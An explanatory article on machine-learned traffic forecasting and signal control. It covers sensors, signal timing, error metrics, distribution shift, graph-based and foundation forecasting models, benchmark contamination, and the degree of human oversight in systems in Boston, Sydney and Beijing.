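# Machine learning in city management: forecasting, traffic control and their reliability

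## How a city measures, forecasts and controls

Cities use machine learning, meaning models fitted to past records rather than rules written by hand, to forecast demand on public services and in some cases to run them. They forecast traffic, electricity and water use, floods and emergency calls this way, and some let software set their traffic signals. A forecast is a number for a place and a time, such as how many cars will reach a junction between 8:00 and 8:05. Control is a decision that changes what happens on the street, such as which approach gets the green light and for how long.

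Traffic is the best documented of these uses, and a single junction with signals has all the parts of a larger system, arranged in a loop. Sensors measure the traffic. Software estimates the present state from the measurements, and a model uses that estimate to forecast the next few minutes. A controller then sets the signals, and the next measurements reflect the change.

The loop of measuring and controlling traffic is older than machine learning. The US National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a handbook for signal engineers, describes road users, detectors, controller and lights as one continuous process. Detectors send a message when somebody approaches, the controller applies rules programmed by an engineer, and the lights show who may go. None of these steps involves a forecast. Adding one makes it possible to act before a queue forms, but also introduces another possible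 source of error.

### One junction at eight in the morning

In this example, a busy north-south main street crosses a quieter side street. Each round of the lights lasts 100 seconds, and the side street has a green light for 34 of them. In each lane, roughly one queued car crosses the stop line every two seconds, so about seventeen get through per round. One morning, twenty arrive per round.

If twenty cars reach a junction in each signal cycle but only seventeen can pass, the detector at the stop line counts seventeen every cycle while the queue grows by three. After ten cycles, a little under seventeen minutes, thirty cars are waiting and the count has not changed. The National Academies glossary defines demand as the number of users who want to pass and volume as the number who do, which the junction's capacity limits. The detector measures volume, so estimating the present state means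 working out the demand from other evidence, such as a second detector further back or the share of time that a car is over the sensor, which engineers call occupancy. Software that treats seventeen as the demand will leave the green time unchanged.

Suppose the estimate is right and the model forecasts twenty arrivals a round for the next quarter of an hour. The controller moves six seconds of green from the main street to the side street. The change may not take effect at once, because real controllers often run a countdown before a newly requested green begins. Once it does, twenty cars get through each round, which stops the queue from growing but does not shrink it. The detector now counts twenty because the longer green lets more cars through, even though no driver has changed plans.

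Each stage can differ from what the system's builders assumed. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers trained in a simulator, sorts these differences into four kinds: what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how traffic moves, and what objective the city really has. The objective is easy to overlook. For example, a controller can minimise car delay perfectly at a junction where the city cares more about how long pedestrians wait to cross.

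### What the sensors measure

Road sensors differ in what they miss, and those differences affect every later stage. The *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022) of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) compares the main types. The inductive loop is a coil of wire in the road surface that carries a small alternating current. A car passing over it disturbs the magnetic field, and the electronics register a vehicle. Loops give the best counts of the common technologies, work in rain, fog and snow, and can last more than twenty years. But installing or repairing one requires closing the lane, and installation also requires cutting the road.

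Microwave radar sensors, mounted beside or above the road, detect echoes from passing vehicles. They measure speed directly and cover several lanes, but sometimes miss a car hidden behind another. Simpler radar sensors, which detect only the frequency change caused by motion, cannot register a stopped vehicle, which is a serious fault at a red light but a minor one on a motorway. Cameras with image-reading software cover many lanes, and engineers can redraw their detection zones on a screen, but bad weather makes them less reliable. Cities still use human observers with counting sheets, mainly to check the equipment.

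Probe data come from phones and connected cars that report their positions. They need no equipment in the road and show whole journeys, including where drivers stopped and for how long. However, they cover only a sample of vehicles. If one car in ten reports its position, a queue of ten cars contains no reporting car about a third of the time.

### Phase, cycle, split and offset

Signal engineers call a set of movements that get green together a phase. The simplest crossroads has two phases, one for the main street and one for the side street. Separate arrows for turning traffic add more. A cycle is one full round of all the phases, which takes 100 seconds at the crossroads above.

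A split is one phase's share of the cycle. In the National Academies manual, it includes the green, the yellow and the short all-red interval that clears the junction, so the splits have to fit within the cycle. The side street's 34 seconds of green, 4 of yellow and 2 of all-red make a split of 40 seconds, and the main street has the other 60. Moving six seconds from the main street to the side street changes the splits to 46 and 54 without changing the cycle length.

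Each split has a minimum and a maximum length. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by the National Academies manual, gives a typical minimum green of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a limit above 40 miles per hour, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A maximum green limits how long everybody else waits, even if a broken detector keeps signaling that cars are present. Pedestrians also need a minimum crossing time. Boston's standards give at least 20 seconds to a 45-foot crosswalk, however many cars are waiting.

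The offset is the delay between the cycles of neighbouring signals. If a second junction is 400 metres north of the first, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes about 29 seconds to reach it. A group of northbound cars therefore arrives as the light changes if the second green starts 29 seconds after the first. Southbound cars need the first junction to turn green 29 seconds after the second, which on a 100-second cycle is an offset of 71 seconds. One offset suits both directions perfectly only if the drive takes half a cycle (50 seconds, or about 700 metres at this speed) or a multiple of half a cycle.

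Engineers therefore usually favor traffic in one direction or compromise between the two, and either choice delays people off the main street. Signals in a coordinated group generally share one cycle length, and the manual reports that many complaints about coordination come from people held at a red light while nobody is using the green.

### Scoring a forecast

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a forecast's misses, in the units of the thing forecast. For n forecasts it is

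MAE = (1/n) × Σ |actual value − forecast value|.

Suppose a model forecasts 40, 50 and 60 cars for three successive five-minute periods, and 44, 47 and 65 arrive. The errors are 4, 3 and 5 cars, so the MAE is 4 cars. The absolute value bars in the formula remove the signs of the errors. If the signs were kept, the forecast that was 3 too high would partly cancel the two that were too low, and the average would be 2, which understates how far off the forecasts were.

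An MAE of 4 means little alone. A miss of four cars is modest where sixty arrive and very poor where six do, and a method that costs nothing might have done as well. That is why forecasters compare a new model with a baseline, a simple method that it must beat. One common baseline repeats the last reading. Another is the historical average, which forecasts the past mean for the same place, weekday and time of day. Here are both on the same three periods, with a last reading of 42 at the start:

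| Period | Cars that arrived | Model | Last reading repeated | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00–8:05 | 44 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| 8:05–8:10 | 47 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| 8:10–8:15 | 65 | 60 | 47 | 55 |
| **MAE** | | **4.0** | **7.7** | **4.7** |

The model has the lowest error, but it beats the historical average, which needs no live data, by only 0.7 of a car. It wins only because of the last period. Both baselines were closer at 8:00, and all three methods missed by three cars at 8:05. If 50 cars had come after 8:10 instead of 65, the model would have finished last, with an MAE of 5.7 against 2.7 for the repeated reading and 3.0 for the historical average. How good a forecaster looks therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with and on how many sudden changes the test period contains.

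### When the data change

A model learns from one body of data and then works on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the two. Write X for what the model receives, say the queue lengths and recent counts at the junction, and Y for the outcome it must predict, say the number of cars in the next five minutes. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

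P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. If their product, the joint distribution, has changed, at least one of these two factors has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. For example, a concert ends and 45 cars queue on an approach where the training data never had more than 20. Each car still takes about two seconds to cross the line, so the relation between queue and outcome is unchanged, but the model has no data from that range. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shortage of data points, which more training data can fix where a city can collect them.

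Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). If a contractor closes one of two lanes just beyond the junction, a queue of fifteen cars, which appears on hundreds of mornings in the records, now takes far longer to clear. More records from before the closure would not help, because they show how long queues took to clear with both lanes open. Concept shift is also harder to detect than unusual inputs, which are visible as soon as they arrive, because it appears only once outcomes come in and the prediction errors grow.

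Whether a change counts as a shift in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome depends on what the sensors cover. Taschin and colleagues describe a junction where the lanes look exactly as they did in training, yet traffic develops differently over the following minutes because the present queue does not show how many cars are on their way. With a detector upstream, part of that difference would appear as a change in the inputs. Definitions also vary. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "concept shift" only for cases where the inputs stay stable, while Taschin and colleagues require only that the relation change. The looser definition fits roads better because a lane closure changes how queues clear and, within the hour, also changes how long they are and which way people drive.

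The 2026 paper also lists sensor replacement as a typical cause of covariate shift. This is only partly right at a junction, because a new sensor can change the relation between the inputs and the predicted outcome as well as the inputs themselves. If the new detector counts bicycles and the old one did not, a reading of twenty no longer means twenty cars.

These problems are not unique to learned models. A fixed timing plan also assumes a particular distribution of traffic, and the National Academies manual warns of delays on side streets when the weekday plan runs on a public holiday. Learned systems can also cause the data to change. In the example above, the controller's six seconds changed how many cars a given queue sends across the line, so a city that installs a new controller may change the distribution of the data its existing forecaster receives.

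### Who or what acts on the output

Systems with similar sensors and models differ in how much they are allowed to do without human supervision. This matters for reliability because it determines whether an engineer, a set of fixed limits, or only the system's own checks can stop a wrong output before it affects the street.

In the lightest arrangement, software gives advice that an engineer accepts or rejects, as with Google's Green Light. It infers a junction's present timing from the movement of phones and proposes small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that city engineers review each proposal and implement it with their existing tools. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that runs to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. Boston has used the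 service since 2024. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the review matters because the software occasionally infers the wrong phases, especially where many roads meet, and does not weigh pedestrians' interests. A longer cycle near a train station, for example, might help cars but make things worse for the pedestrians who are most of the street's users.

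When traffic signals adjust automatically within set limits, engineers still design the system but no longer make each timing decision. The Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS) dates from 1975, long before controllers used machine learning, and is now used at more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains that detectors report vehicle counts and traffic density at the end of every green, and the system then adjusts splits, cycle and offsets. The operator sets the outer limits, and the system is free to optimise within them, according to *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* from AITPM, an Australian association of traffic professionals. A bad reading can therefore make a junction less efficient, but it cannot push the timing past those limits.

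A fully automatic control system measures traffic and changes the lights without a person approving each plan. Since June 2026 such a system has operated at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). Its five software agents, each a program with one task, handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent scans the district around the clock for more than thirty kinds of event, such as congestion or a queue spilling back into the previous junction. The optimisation agent writes a new timing plan and the control agent sends it to the signals. The system uses navigation data, roadside video and road network data. A full round of inspection takes 15 to 20 minutes.

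The newspaper describes no approval step between making a plan and changing the traffic lights. The evaluation agent is part of the same system as the agents whose work it scores. If it also uses the same navigation data and video, errors in those inputs could distort both the plan and its evaluation.

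## How traffic forecasting models work

A traffic forecaster turns the latest readings from a group of road sensors into estimates of the next ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, stated the task in the form that most later work follows. A graph, meaning a set of points joined by connections, represents N sensors and the roads between them. X(t) is the list of all N readings at time step t. The model is a function that takes the last T′ lists and the graph G, and returns the next T lists:

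[X(t−T′+1), …, X(t); G] → [X(t+1), …, X(t+T)].

Models usually predict the next T = 12 readings. With a reading every five minutes, the forecast covers the next hour, and researchers report the error at 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

Li and colleagues also assembled two datasets that researchers still use to compare models. METR-LA holds speeds from 207 loop detectors on Los Angeles County highways from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY holds speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area from January to May 2017. Models are trained on the first 70% of each record, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%. LargeST, a newer dataset, holds vehicle counts instead of speeds. Its San Diego part, LargeST-SD, has 716 sensors and a reading every 15 minutes, so 12 steps cover three hours. All three datasets come from Californian highways, where no traffic lights interrupt the flow, so a low error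 on them is only indirect evidence that a model would forecast well on city streets with traffic lights.

### What a model has to beat

Persistence is a forecast that repeats the last reading. Whether it beats the historical average depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose rush hour starts early one Tuesday, and at 7:30 a sensor reads 42 mph when the Tuesday average for that time is 55 mph.

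| Time | Actual speed | Persistence | Historical average | Average with fading gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:35 | 40 | 42 | 53 | 41.3 |
| 7:45 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 37.9 |
| 8:00 | 33 | 42 | 36 | 30.8 |
| 8:30 | 31 | 42 | 29 | 27.7 |
| **MAE** | | **6.8** | **7.0** | **1.9** |

A persistence forecast, which assumes the current speed will continue, is off by 2 mph after five minutes and by 11 mph after an hour. The historical average is off by 13 mph after five minutes and by 2 mph after an hour. Their overall errors are nearly equal, so a single average over the hour doesn't show that persistence is more accurate at five minutes and the historical average is more accurate at an hour.

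The last column combines the two by subtracting a shrinking share of this morning's 13 mph gap from the historical average: 90% at 7:35, then 70%, 40% and 10%. These fractions are invented for the example, but a simple regression can estimate real ones from past days.

Real data show the same pattern. In tests by Li and colleagues on the METR-LA dataset, the historical average was off by 4.16 mph at every horizon. ARIMA, a classical statistical method that extrapolates from recent readings, was off by 3.99 mph at 15 minutes and 6.90 mph at an hour. A recurrent neural network without a road graph was off by only 3.44 mph at 15 minutes, but its error of 4.37 mph at an hour was still worse than the historical average. To do better an hour ahead, a model needs information beyond one sensor's own past readings.

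### DCRNN: spreading readings along the road

Much of that information lies further down the road. Queues grow backwards, so a slow sensor ahead often means that traffic here will slow within minutes. DCRNN, the model that Li and colleagues built, uses this by first giving each pair of sensors a weight:

W(i, j) = exp(−dist(i, j)² / σ²) if dist(i, j) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise.

Here dist(i, j) is the distance by road from sensor i to sensor j, σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and κ is a cut-off. If σ is 3 kilometres, a sensor 1 kilometre ahead gets a weight of 0.89 and one 6 kilometres ahead gets 0.02. Road distance matters because two sensors on opposite sides of a highway can be a few metres apart and record very different speeds.

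The model then combines readings by diffusion convolution:

Z = Σₖ [ θₖ,₁ (D_O⁻¹ W)ᵏ + θₖ,₂ (D_I⁻¹ Wᵀ)ᵏ ] X, for k = 0 to K − 1.

D_O⁻¹ divides each row of W by its sum, so multiplying the readings X by D_O⁻¹W replaces each sensor's reading with a weighted average of the readings downstream. Raising D_O⁻¹W to the power k repeats this step k times. With k = 0 each sensor keeps its own reading, k = 1 brings in the next sensors downstream, and k = 2 reaches those beyond them. The term with Wᵀ does the same for sensors upstream. Training sets the weights θ.

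Suppose a sensor reads 60 mph and two sensors ahead of it read 40 and 20 mph. Their shares of the first sensor's row in the matrix are 0.75 and 0.25, ignoring its link to itself. One step of diffusion gives 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35 mph. If θ is 0.6 for k = 0 (the sensor's own reading) and 0.4 for k = 1 (one diffusion step), and upstream sensors contribute nothing, the output is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50 mph. The slow traffic ahead lowers the output before the sensor itself registers any change. A real layer computes many such combinations at once.

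For the time dimension DCRNN uses a gated recurrent unit, a network that carries a memory H from step to step:

H(t) = u × H(t−1) + (1 − u) × C(t).

C(t) is a candidate memory that includes the new readings, and u, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. DCRNN puts diffusion convolution inside this unit, so each sensor's memory also depends on neighbouring sensors. One network of these units processes the history, and a second forecasts one step at a time, using each forecast as input for the next.

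This step-by-step output creates a small distribution shift of its own. During training the second network can receive the true previous reading, but in use it has only its own forecast, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore increasingly replaced true readings with the model's forecasts during training. DCRNN's errors on METR-LA were 2.77, 3.15 and 3.60 mph for forecasts 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

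### Graph WaveNet: learning which sensors matter

Distance is only a guess at which sensors affect each other. Two distant on-ramps may fill at the same time because they serve the same office district, and two nearby sensors may have little in common. Graph WaveNet, which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, introduced, learns an additional set of connections from the data:

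A = SoftMax(ReLU(E₁ E₂ᵀ)).

Each sensor has two short lists of numbers, one in E₁ for its role as a source and one in E₂ for its role as a target. The dot product of one sensor's source list and another's target list gives a score for the pair. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and SoftMax converts each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, producing the matrix A. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 become shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so pairs with zero or negative scores keep a small, equal share. The model adds A to the distance-based graph, or uses A alone where no road map exists.

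Graph WaveNet also replaces the recurrent memory with dilated causal convolution, a weighted sum of past readings at regular gaps:

y(t) = Σₛ f(s) × x(t − d × s).

Each layer combines two inputs. In the first layer these are a reading and the one before it. The inputs are two steps apart in the second layer and four steps apart in the third. After three layers, each output depends on eight readings, or 40 minutes of data, and every further layer that doubles the spacing also doubles that span. The model forecasts all 12 future steps at once, which avoids feeding forecasts back as inputs. Wu and colleagues reported errors of 2.69, 3.07 and 3.53 mph on METR-LA, between 2% and 3% below DCRNN's.

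### STAEformer: attention with learned places and times

The connections in A are the same at three in the morning and at rush hour. Attention, the operation at the core of the transformer networks behind language models, computes new ones for every input. From the data at each sensor it derives two vectors, a query q and a key k. The share that sensor i gives to sensor j depends on how well they match:

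share(i, j) = SoftMax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The output for sensor i is an average over all sensors with these shares as weights.

Attention alone does not take into account a sensor's location or the time. STAEformer, a transformer published in 2023, adds this information through embeddings, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. It has embeddings for the time of day and the day of the week, and one for each combination of sensor and position in the input window. The network applies attention across time steps and then across sensors. It needs no road map, because sensors that record similar traffic can end up with similar embeddings.

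An embedding for a particular sensor also ties the model to that sensor. DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and STAEformer all train on records from the network they will forecast, so a city has to collect those records before it can use one of these models.

### Chronos-2 and TimesFM: forecasting without local training

A time-series foundation model removes that requirement. It trains once on millions of series from many fields, and its weights then stay fixed. It needs only a new sensor's recent history to forecast that sensor's readings zero-shot.

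Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe Amazon's model in four stages:

1. It rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its history, then compresses extreme values.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 16 readings, which at five-minute intervals is 80 minutes each, and turns every patch into a vector.
3. It alternates two kinds of attention. Time attention links the patches within one series, and group attention links different series at the same moment.
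4. For each future step it returns 21 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The middle one, the median, serves as the single forecast.

In Chronos-2, the user decides which series form a group. By default each series is its own group, and an option called cross-learning puts all the series in a batch into one group. The model accepts up to 8,192 past readings, or about four weeks of five-minute data. Its training data combined about 50 million real series, many made by mixing original ones, with more than 20 million artificial series.

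Google's TimesFM has a similar purpose but handles each series separately. It divides a series into patches of 32 readings and extends it from left to right, like a language model extending a text. Neither model has a map of the roads, but Chronos-2 can infer links between sensors from their histories if the user groups the sensors.

### Accuracy on the standard tests

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) compared all five designs in November 2026. They trained DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and STAEformer on each dataset's standard training period. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 ran zero-shot on the last 512 readings of each sensor, with no information from other sensors. The table gives the MAE on the standard test period, averaged over all 12 future steps.

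| Model | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | LargeST-SD (vehicles per 15 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.19 | 2.63 | 27.93 |
| ARIMA | 5.23 | 2.23 | 55.43 |
| DCRNN | 3.16 | 1.61 | 21.20 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.04 | 1.58 | 18.50 |
| STAEformer | **2.94** | **1.54** | **18.44** |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 4.65 | 1.84 | 21.70 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 3.91 | 1.69 | 22.20 |

The trained models lead on all three datasets. They are still the models that foundation models need to outperform, although the newest dates from 2023. Their accuracy has improved slowly. From DCRNN to STAEformer, the error fell by 7% on METR-LA, 4% on PEMS-BAY and 13% on LargeST-SD. The improvement on PEMS-BAY is less than a tenth of a mile per hour, which is too small for any signal controller to use.

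The foundation models' results are more uneven. On LargeST-SD, TimesFM and Chronos-2 both come within 5% of DCRNN without any local training. On METR-LA, TimesFM's error is a third higher than STAEformer's, and Chronos-2 does worse than the historical average. The ranking is for the full test period, and it changes considerably on San Diego's weekends.

Zero-shot forecasting saves data collection and engineering work more reliably than it saves computing time. On one high-end graphics processor, Graph WaveNet took 2.2 hours to train on LargeST-SD and STAEformer took 4 hours. Chronos-2 produced zero-shot forecasts for all three datasets in 0.7 hours, but TimesFM's released code took 193 hours.

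### Why other comparisons favour the foundation models

In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (February 2026), Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues tested Chronos-2 zero-shot, meaning without training it on the test datasets. The ten datasets covered highway traffic, city speeds, shared bicycles and electric-car charging. Chronos-2 ranked first on nine and third on the other, METR-LA. On PeMSD4, a set of Californian traffic volumes, its mean absolute error was 18.83 vehicles, against 19.21 for the best of the trained networks.

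The February comparison disagrees with the November results partly because of the models it included. Its strongest trained model on PEMS-BAY was DCRNN, and many of the scores for other networks came from older papers. Chronos-2's mean absolute errors (MAE) were 1.46, 1.71 and 1.95 mph at 15, 30 and 60 minutes, against DCRNN's 1.38, 1.74 and 2.07. The table did not include Graph WaveNet, whose published errors from 2019 are 1.30, 1.63 and 1.95, lower than Chronos-2's at the first two horizons and equal at an hour. Chronos-2 does better on root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, with 3.78 against Graph WaveNet's 4.52 at an hour. A city that cares most about avoiding big misses could therefore reasonably choose a different model from one that goes by MAE.

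The two studies also gave Chronos-2 different inputs. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues gave it a full week of history and switched cross-learning on. The November test used 512 five-minute readings, which covered less than two days, so the model had no reading from the same weekday a week earlier. On METR-LA, the longer history and cross-learning gave errors of 3.31, 3.95 and 4.72 mph at the three horizons, while the November average over the whole hour was 4.65. The historical average scored 4.19 in both studies, so the test data and scoring probably match and the gap comes from how each team ran the model. Even with the better set-up, Chronos-2 was well behind DCRNN on this dataset. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that the sensors in METR-LA interact in complex ways, which a model with an explicit road graph can exploit.

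Several of the other datasets suit a general forecaster. Two cover a single month, so a specialised network has little data to learn from. Others have strong daily and weekly patterns. For New York's Citi Bike trips, the historical average had a lower MAE (1.73) than every trained network in the table, and Chronos-2 improved on it (1.57).

Chronos-2's largest wins need more caution. When it forecast how many charging points were in use in Shenzhen, its error was the same twelve hours ahead as three hours ahead, although errors normally grow further into the future. Cross-learning, which lets the model use other series in the same batch, might be responsible. If a batch contains earlier and later windows of the same series, the later windows include the values the model is meant to forecast for the earlier ones. A repeat of the test could avoid this by putting only windows from the same moment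 in each batch.

Forecasting models have so far differed least in accuracy at city junctions. Mallick, Hasan and White (2026), in *LTV-CTDNet*, used laser scanners at eight locations in Nashville to count left turns, through traffic and right turns on each approach. They used seven months of data to forecast only the next 15 minutes. Repeating the last count gave an MAE of 2.20 vehicles per movement. Two standard recurrent networks scored 1.88 and 1.87, a plain transformer 1.86, zero-shot Chronos-2 1.87 and STAEformer 1.90. Mallick and colleagues' own model scored 1.82, about 2% better than the plain transformer.

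The models may have nearly tied because recent counts already contain most of the information useful for forecasting one step ahead, and small counts are noisy. If an average of ten cars turn left in a quarter of an hour and arrive at random, the count typically varies by about three either way, and no model can predict that variation. With only eight locations, a network like STAEformer also has few neighbours to learn from. The comparison did not include a historical average, so it does not show how close to 1.82 a city could get with a table of past means.

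The Nashville study did find a practical difference that the MAE does not show. Between 11% and 29% of the raw forecasts from the other trained networks were negative numbers of cars. LTV-CTDNet avoids this by forecasting a non-negative total for each approach and the shares of that total turning left, going straight or turning right. For example, a total of 40 with shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives 8, 28 and 4 cars. The three numbers always add up to the total, which makes them easier to use in a signal plan.

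### When the test is already in the training data

Foundation models learn from large collections of public data, and researchers also test them on public data. If a test series was in the training data, which is called contamination, a low error may come from memorisation. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 foundation models. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models.

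Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because datasets change names and units as people copy them. The Elecdemand dataset, for example, is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with its values divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues found a possible overlap in TimesFM, whose developers seem to have used an hourly traffic dataset for both pretraining and a reported test. They also describe indirect leakage. For example, a model trained on one stock index through the COVID-19 crash can do well on another index from the same months because the crash moved both. Similarly, the same events can affect two sensors on one highway.

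Exposure to benchmark data varies greatly between models. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with 137 benchmark datasets. They found 12 of the datasets in the sources of TimesFM 2.0, 19 in those of the original Chronos and 132 in those of Salesforce's Moirai 1. Documentation can be incomplete, so they also developed a test that doesn't rely on it. The test trains the model briefly on the suspect data and measures how fast the error falls and how far the weights move. A large drop in error from a small change in the weights suggests earlier exposure. Easy data can produce the same pattern, so the test compares the result with those of models that never trained on that dataset.

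The evidence on whether these models trained on the traffic benchmarks is incomplete. Bishi and colleagues point out that Moirai trained on a public collection that includes both PEMS-BAY and LargeST. They describe the training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM as not public, but this is no longer true of Chronos-2. Ansari and colleagues list its real datasets, which include hourly and daily LargeST readings from 2017. The overlap with PEMS-BAY is indirect, because both datasets cover Californian highways in the same year. The list does not show that Chronos-2 trained on the 15-minute windows in the November test. Hourly counts probably help little with predicting five-minute speeds.

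Contamination would normally make the foundation models look better than they are, so it cannot explain why they trailed the trained models in November, but it could have inflated their wins elsewhere. One experiment suggests that memorisation is not the main source of Chronos-2's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues trained a version only on artificial series, which cannot contain benchmark data. On a general benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, its error was 45% lower than that of a simple seasonal baseline, compared with 47% lower for the version also trained on real data. Because those tasks come from many fields, the experiment does not settle the question for traffic.

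The Nashville counts are probably cleaner evidence, because the city gave the researchers access to them through a commercial platform rather than a public benchmark. Any city can run an even stricter test by scoring a foundation model only on readings its own sensors recorded after the model's release.

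## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

Researchers usually test traffic models on the weeks that follow the training period, using the same highways and sensors. Conditions in daily use differ more from the training data. Weekends and public holidays follow a calendar. Incidents and road closures start without warning and affect a few streets. A model has no local history for new sensors, new roads or another city. Growth changes traffic gradually, and events such as the 2020 lockdowns change it everywhere within days. All of these are distribution shifts, but they reduce forecast accuracy by very different amounts, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

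### An audit of nine shifts

An engineer who monitors a model may compare incoming readings with older ones and treat a large difference as a warning. Bishi and colleagues tested whether such warnings are raised for the right shifts. They used Chronos-2 and TimesFM without further training and compared each model's errors on weekends with those on weekdays, in off-peak hours with those in peak hours, and on one cluster of neighbouring sensors with those on the rest of the network. Making these three comparisons on each of three datasets, METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and LargeST-SD, gave nine shifts.

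The main measure of severity was the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two lists of readings of equal length, it is the average gap between readings at the same position after both lists are sorted from lowest to highest. The distances below are in each dataset's own units, so they are comparable only within a dataset. The last two columns give the change in MAE.

| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
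|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak hours | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | One sensor cluster | 5.5 | **+18.7%** | **+20.6%** |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak hours | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | One sensor cluster | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | **+28.6%** | **+8.4%** |
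| LargeST-SD | Off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | One sensor cluster | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Both models' errors fell in seven of the nine shifts. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset but were easier to forecast than peak hours. San Diego's weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset, yet Chronos-2's error there rose by 29%, from about 20 to 26 vehicles per 15 minutes.

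Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. Nine cases are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the distance clearly did not rank the harmful shifts highest. The difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did no better. Wasserstein distance may still be useful for comparing unrelated datasets, since Bishi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation above 0.60 between it and foundation-model error across datasets.

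The Los Angeles failure is less clear than the San Diego one. Neither foundation model trained on the other local sensors, so the comparison mostly measures whether one part of the city is harder to forecast than the rest. That part is harder, as shown by the historical average also doing worse there. In San Diego, the best choice of model changed at weekends, when the historical average had a lower MAE (21.57 vehicles) than TimesFM (23.82) or Chronos-2 (26.14). Among the six models that Bishi and colleagues ranked, Chronos-2 fell from second place on weekdays to fifth at weekends.

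Almost all of the increase in Chronos-2's error came on Saturdays, when its error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the input history is a likely explanation. At 15-minute intervals, the models' 512 readings cover five days and eight hours. A forecast made at 8:00 on a Saturday therefore used history that began at 0:00 on Monday and contained no earlier weekend day. By Sunday morning, the history included all of Saturday.

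### Why a large shift can be harmless

Chronos-2 rescales every input window by its own mean and standard deviation, runs the network, and then reverses the rescaling. If x is the list of past readings, m(x) its mean, s(x) its standard deviation and g the network, the forecast is

f(x) = s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Suppose all readings change by the same rule, from x to ax + b, with a greater than zero. The mean becomes a × m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a × s(x). The normalized input is then

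(ax + b − a × m(x) − b) / (a × s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

which is the input the network had before. Its output is also the same, and reversing the normalization gives

f(ax + b) = a × s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a × m(x) + b = a f(x) + b.

If traffic halves on a road where three successive counts were 100, 120 and 140, the counts become 50, 60 and 70. The sorted counts differ by 50, 60 and 70, so the Wasserstein distance between the two windows is the average of these differences, 60. The means are 120 and 60, and the standard deviations are about 16.3 and 8.2. Both windows normalize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a model that forecasts 150 for the first must forecast 75 for the second. If the true counts are 160 and 80, the forecasts are off by 10 and 5 cars. The absolute error has halved, but the percentage error is the same.

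Adding a constant b = 1,000 makes the distance 1,000 but leaves the error the same. When Bishi and colleagues tested the released models, doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts, and adding 1,000 changed its error by only 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM normalizes in a similar way and passed the same checks.

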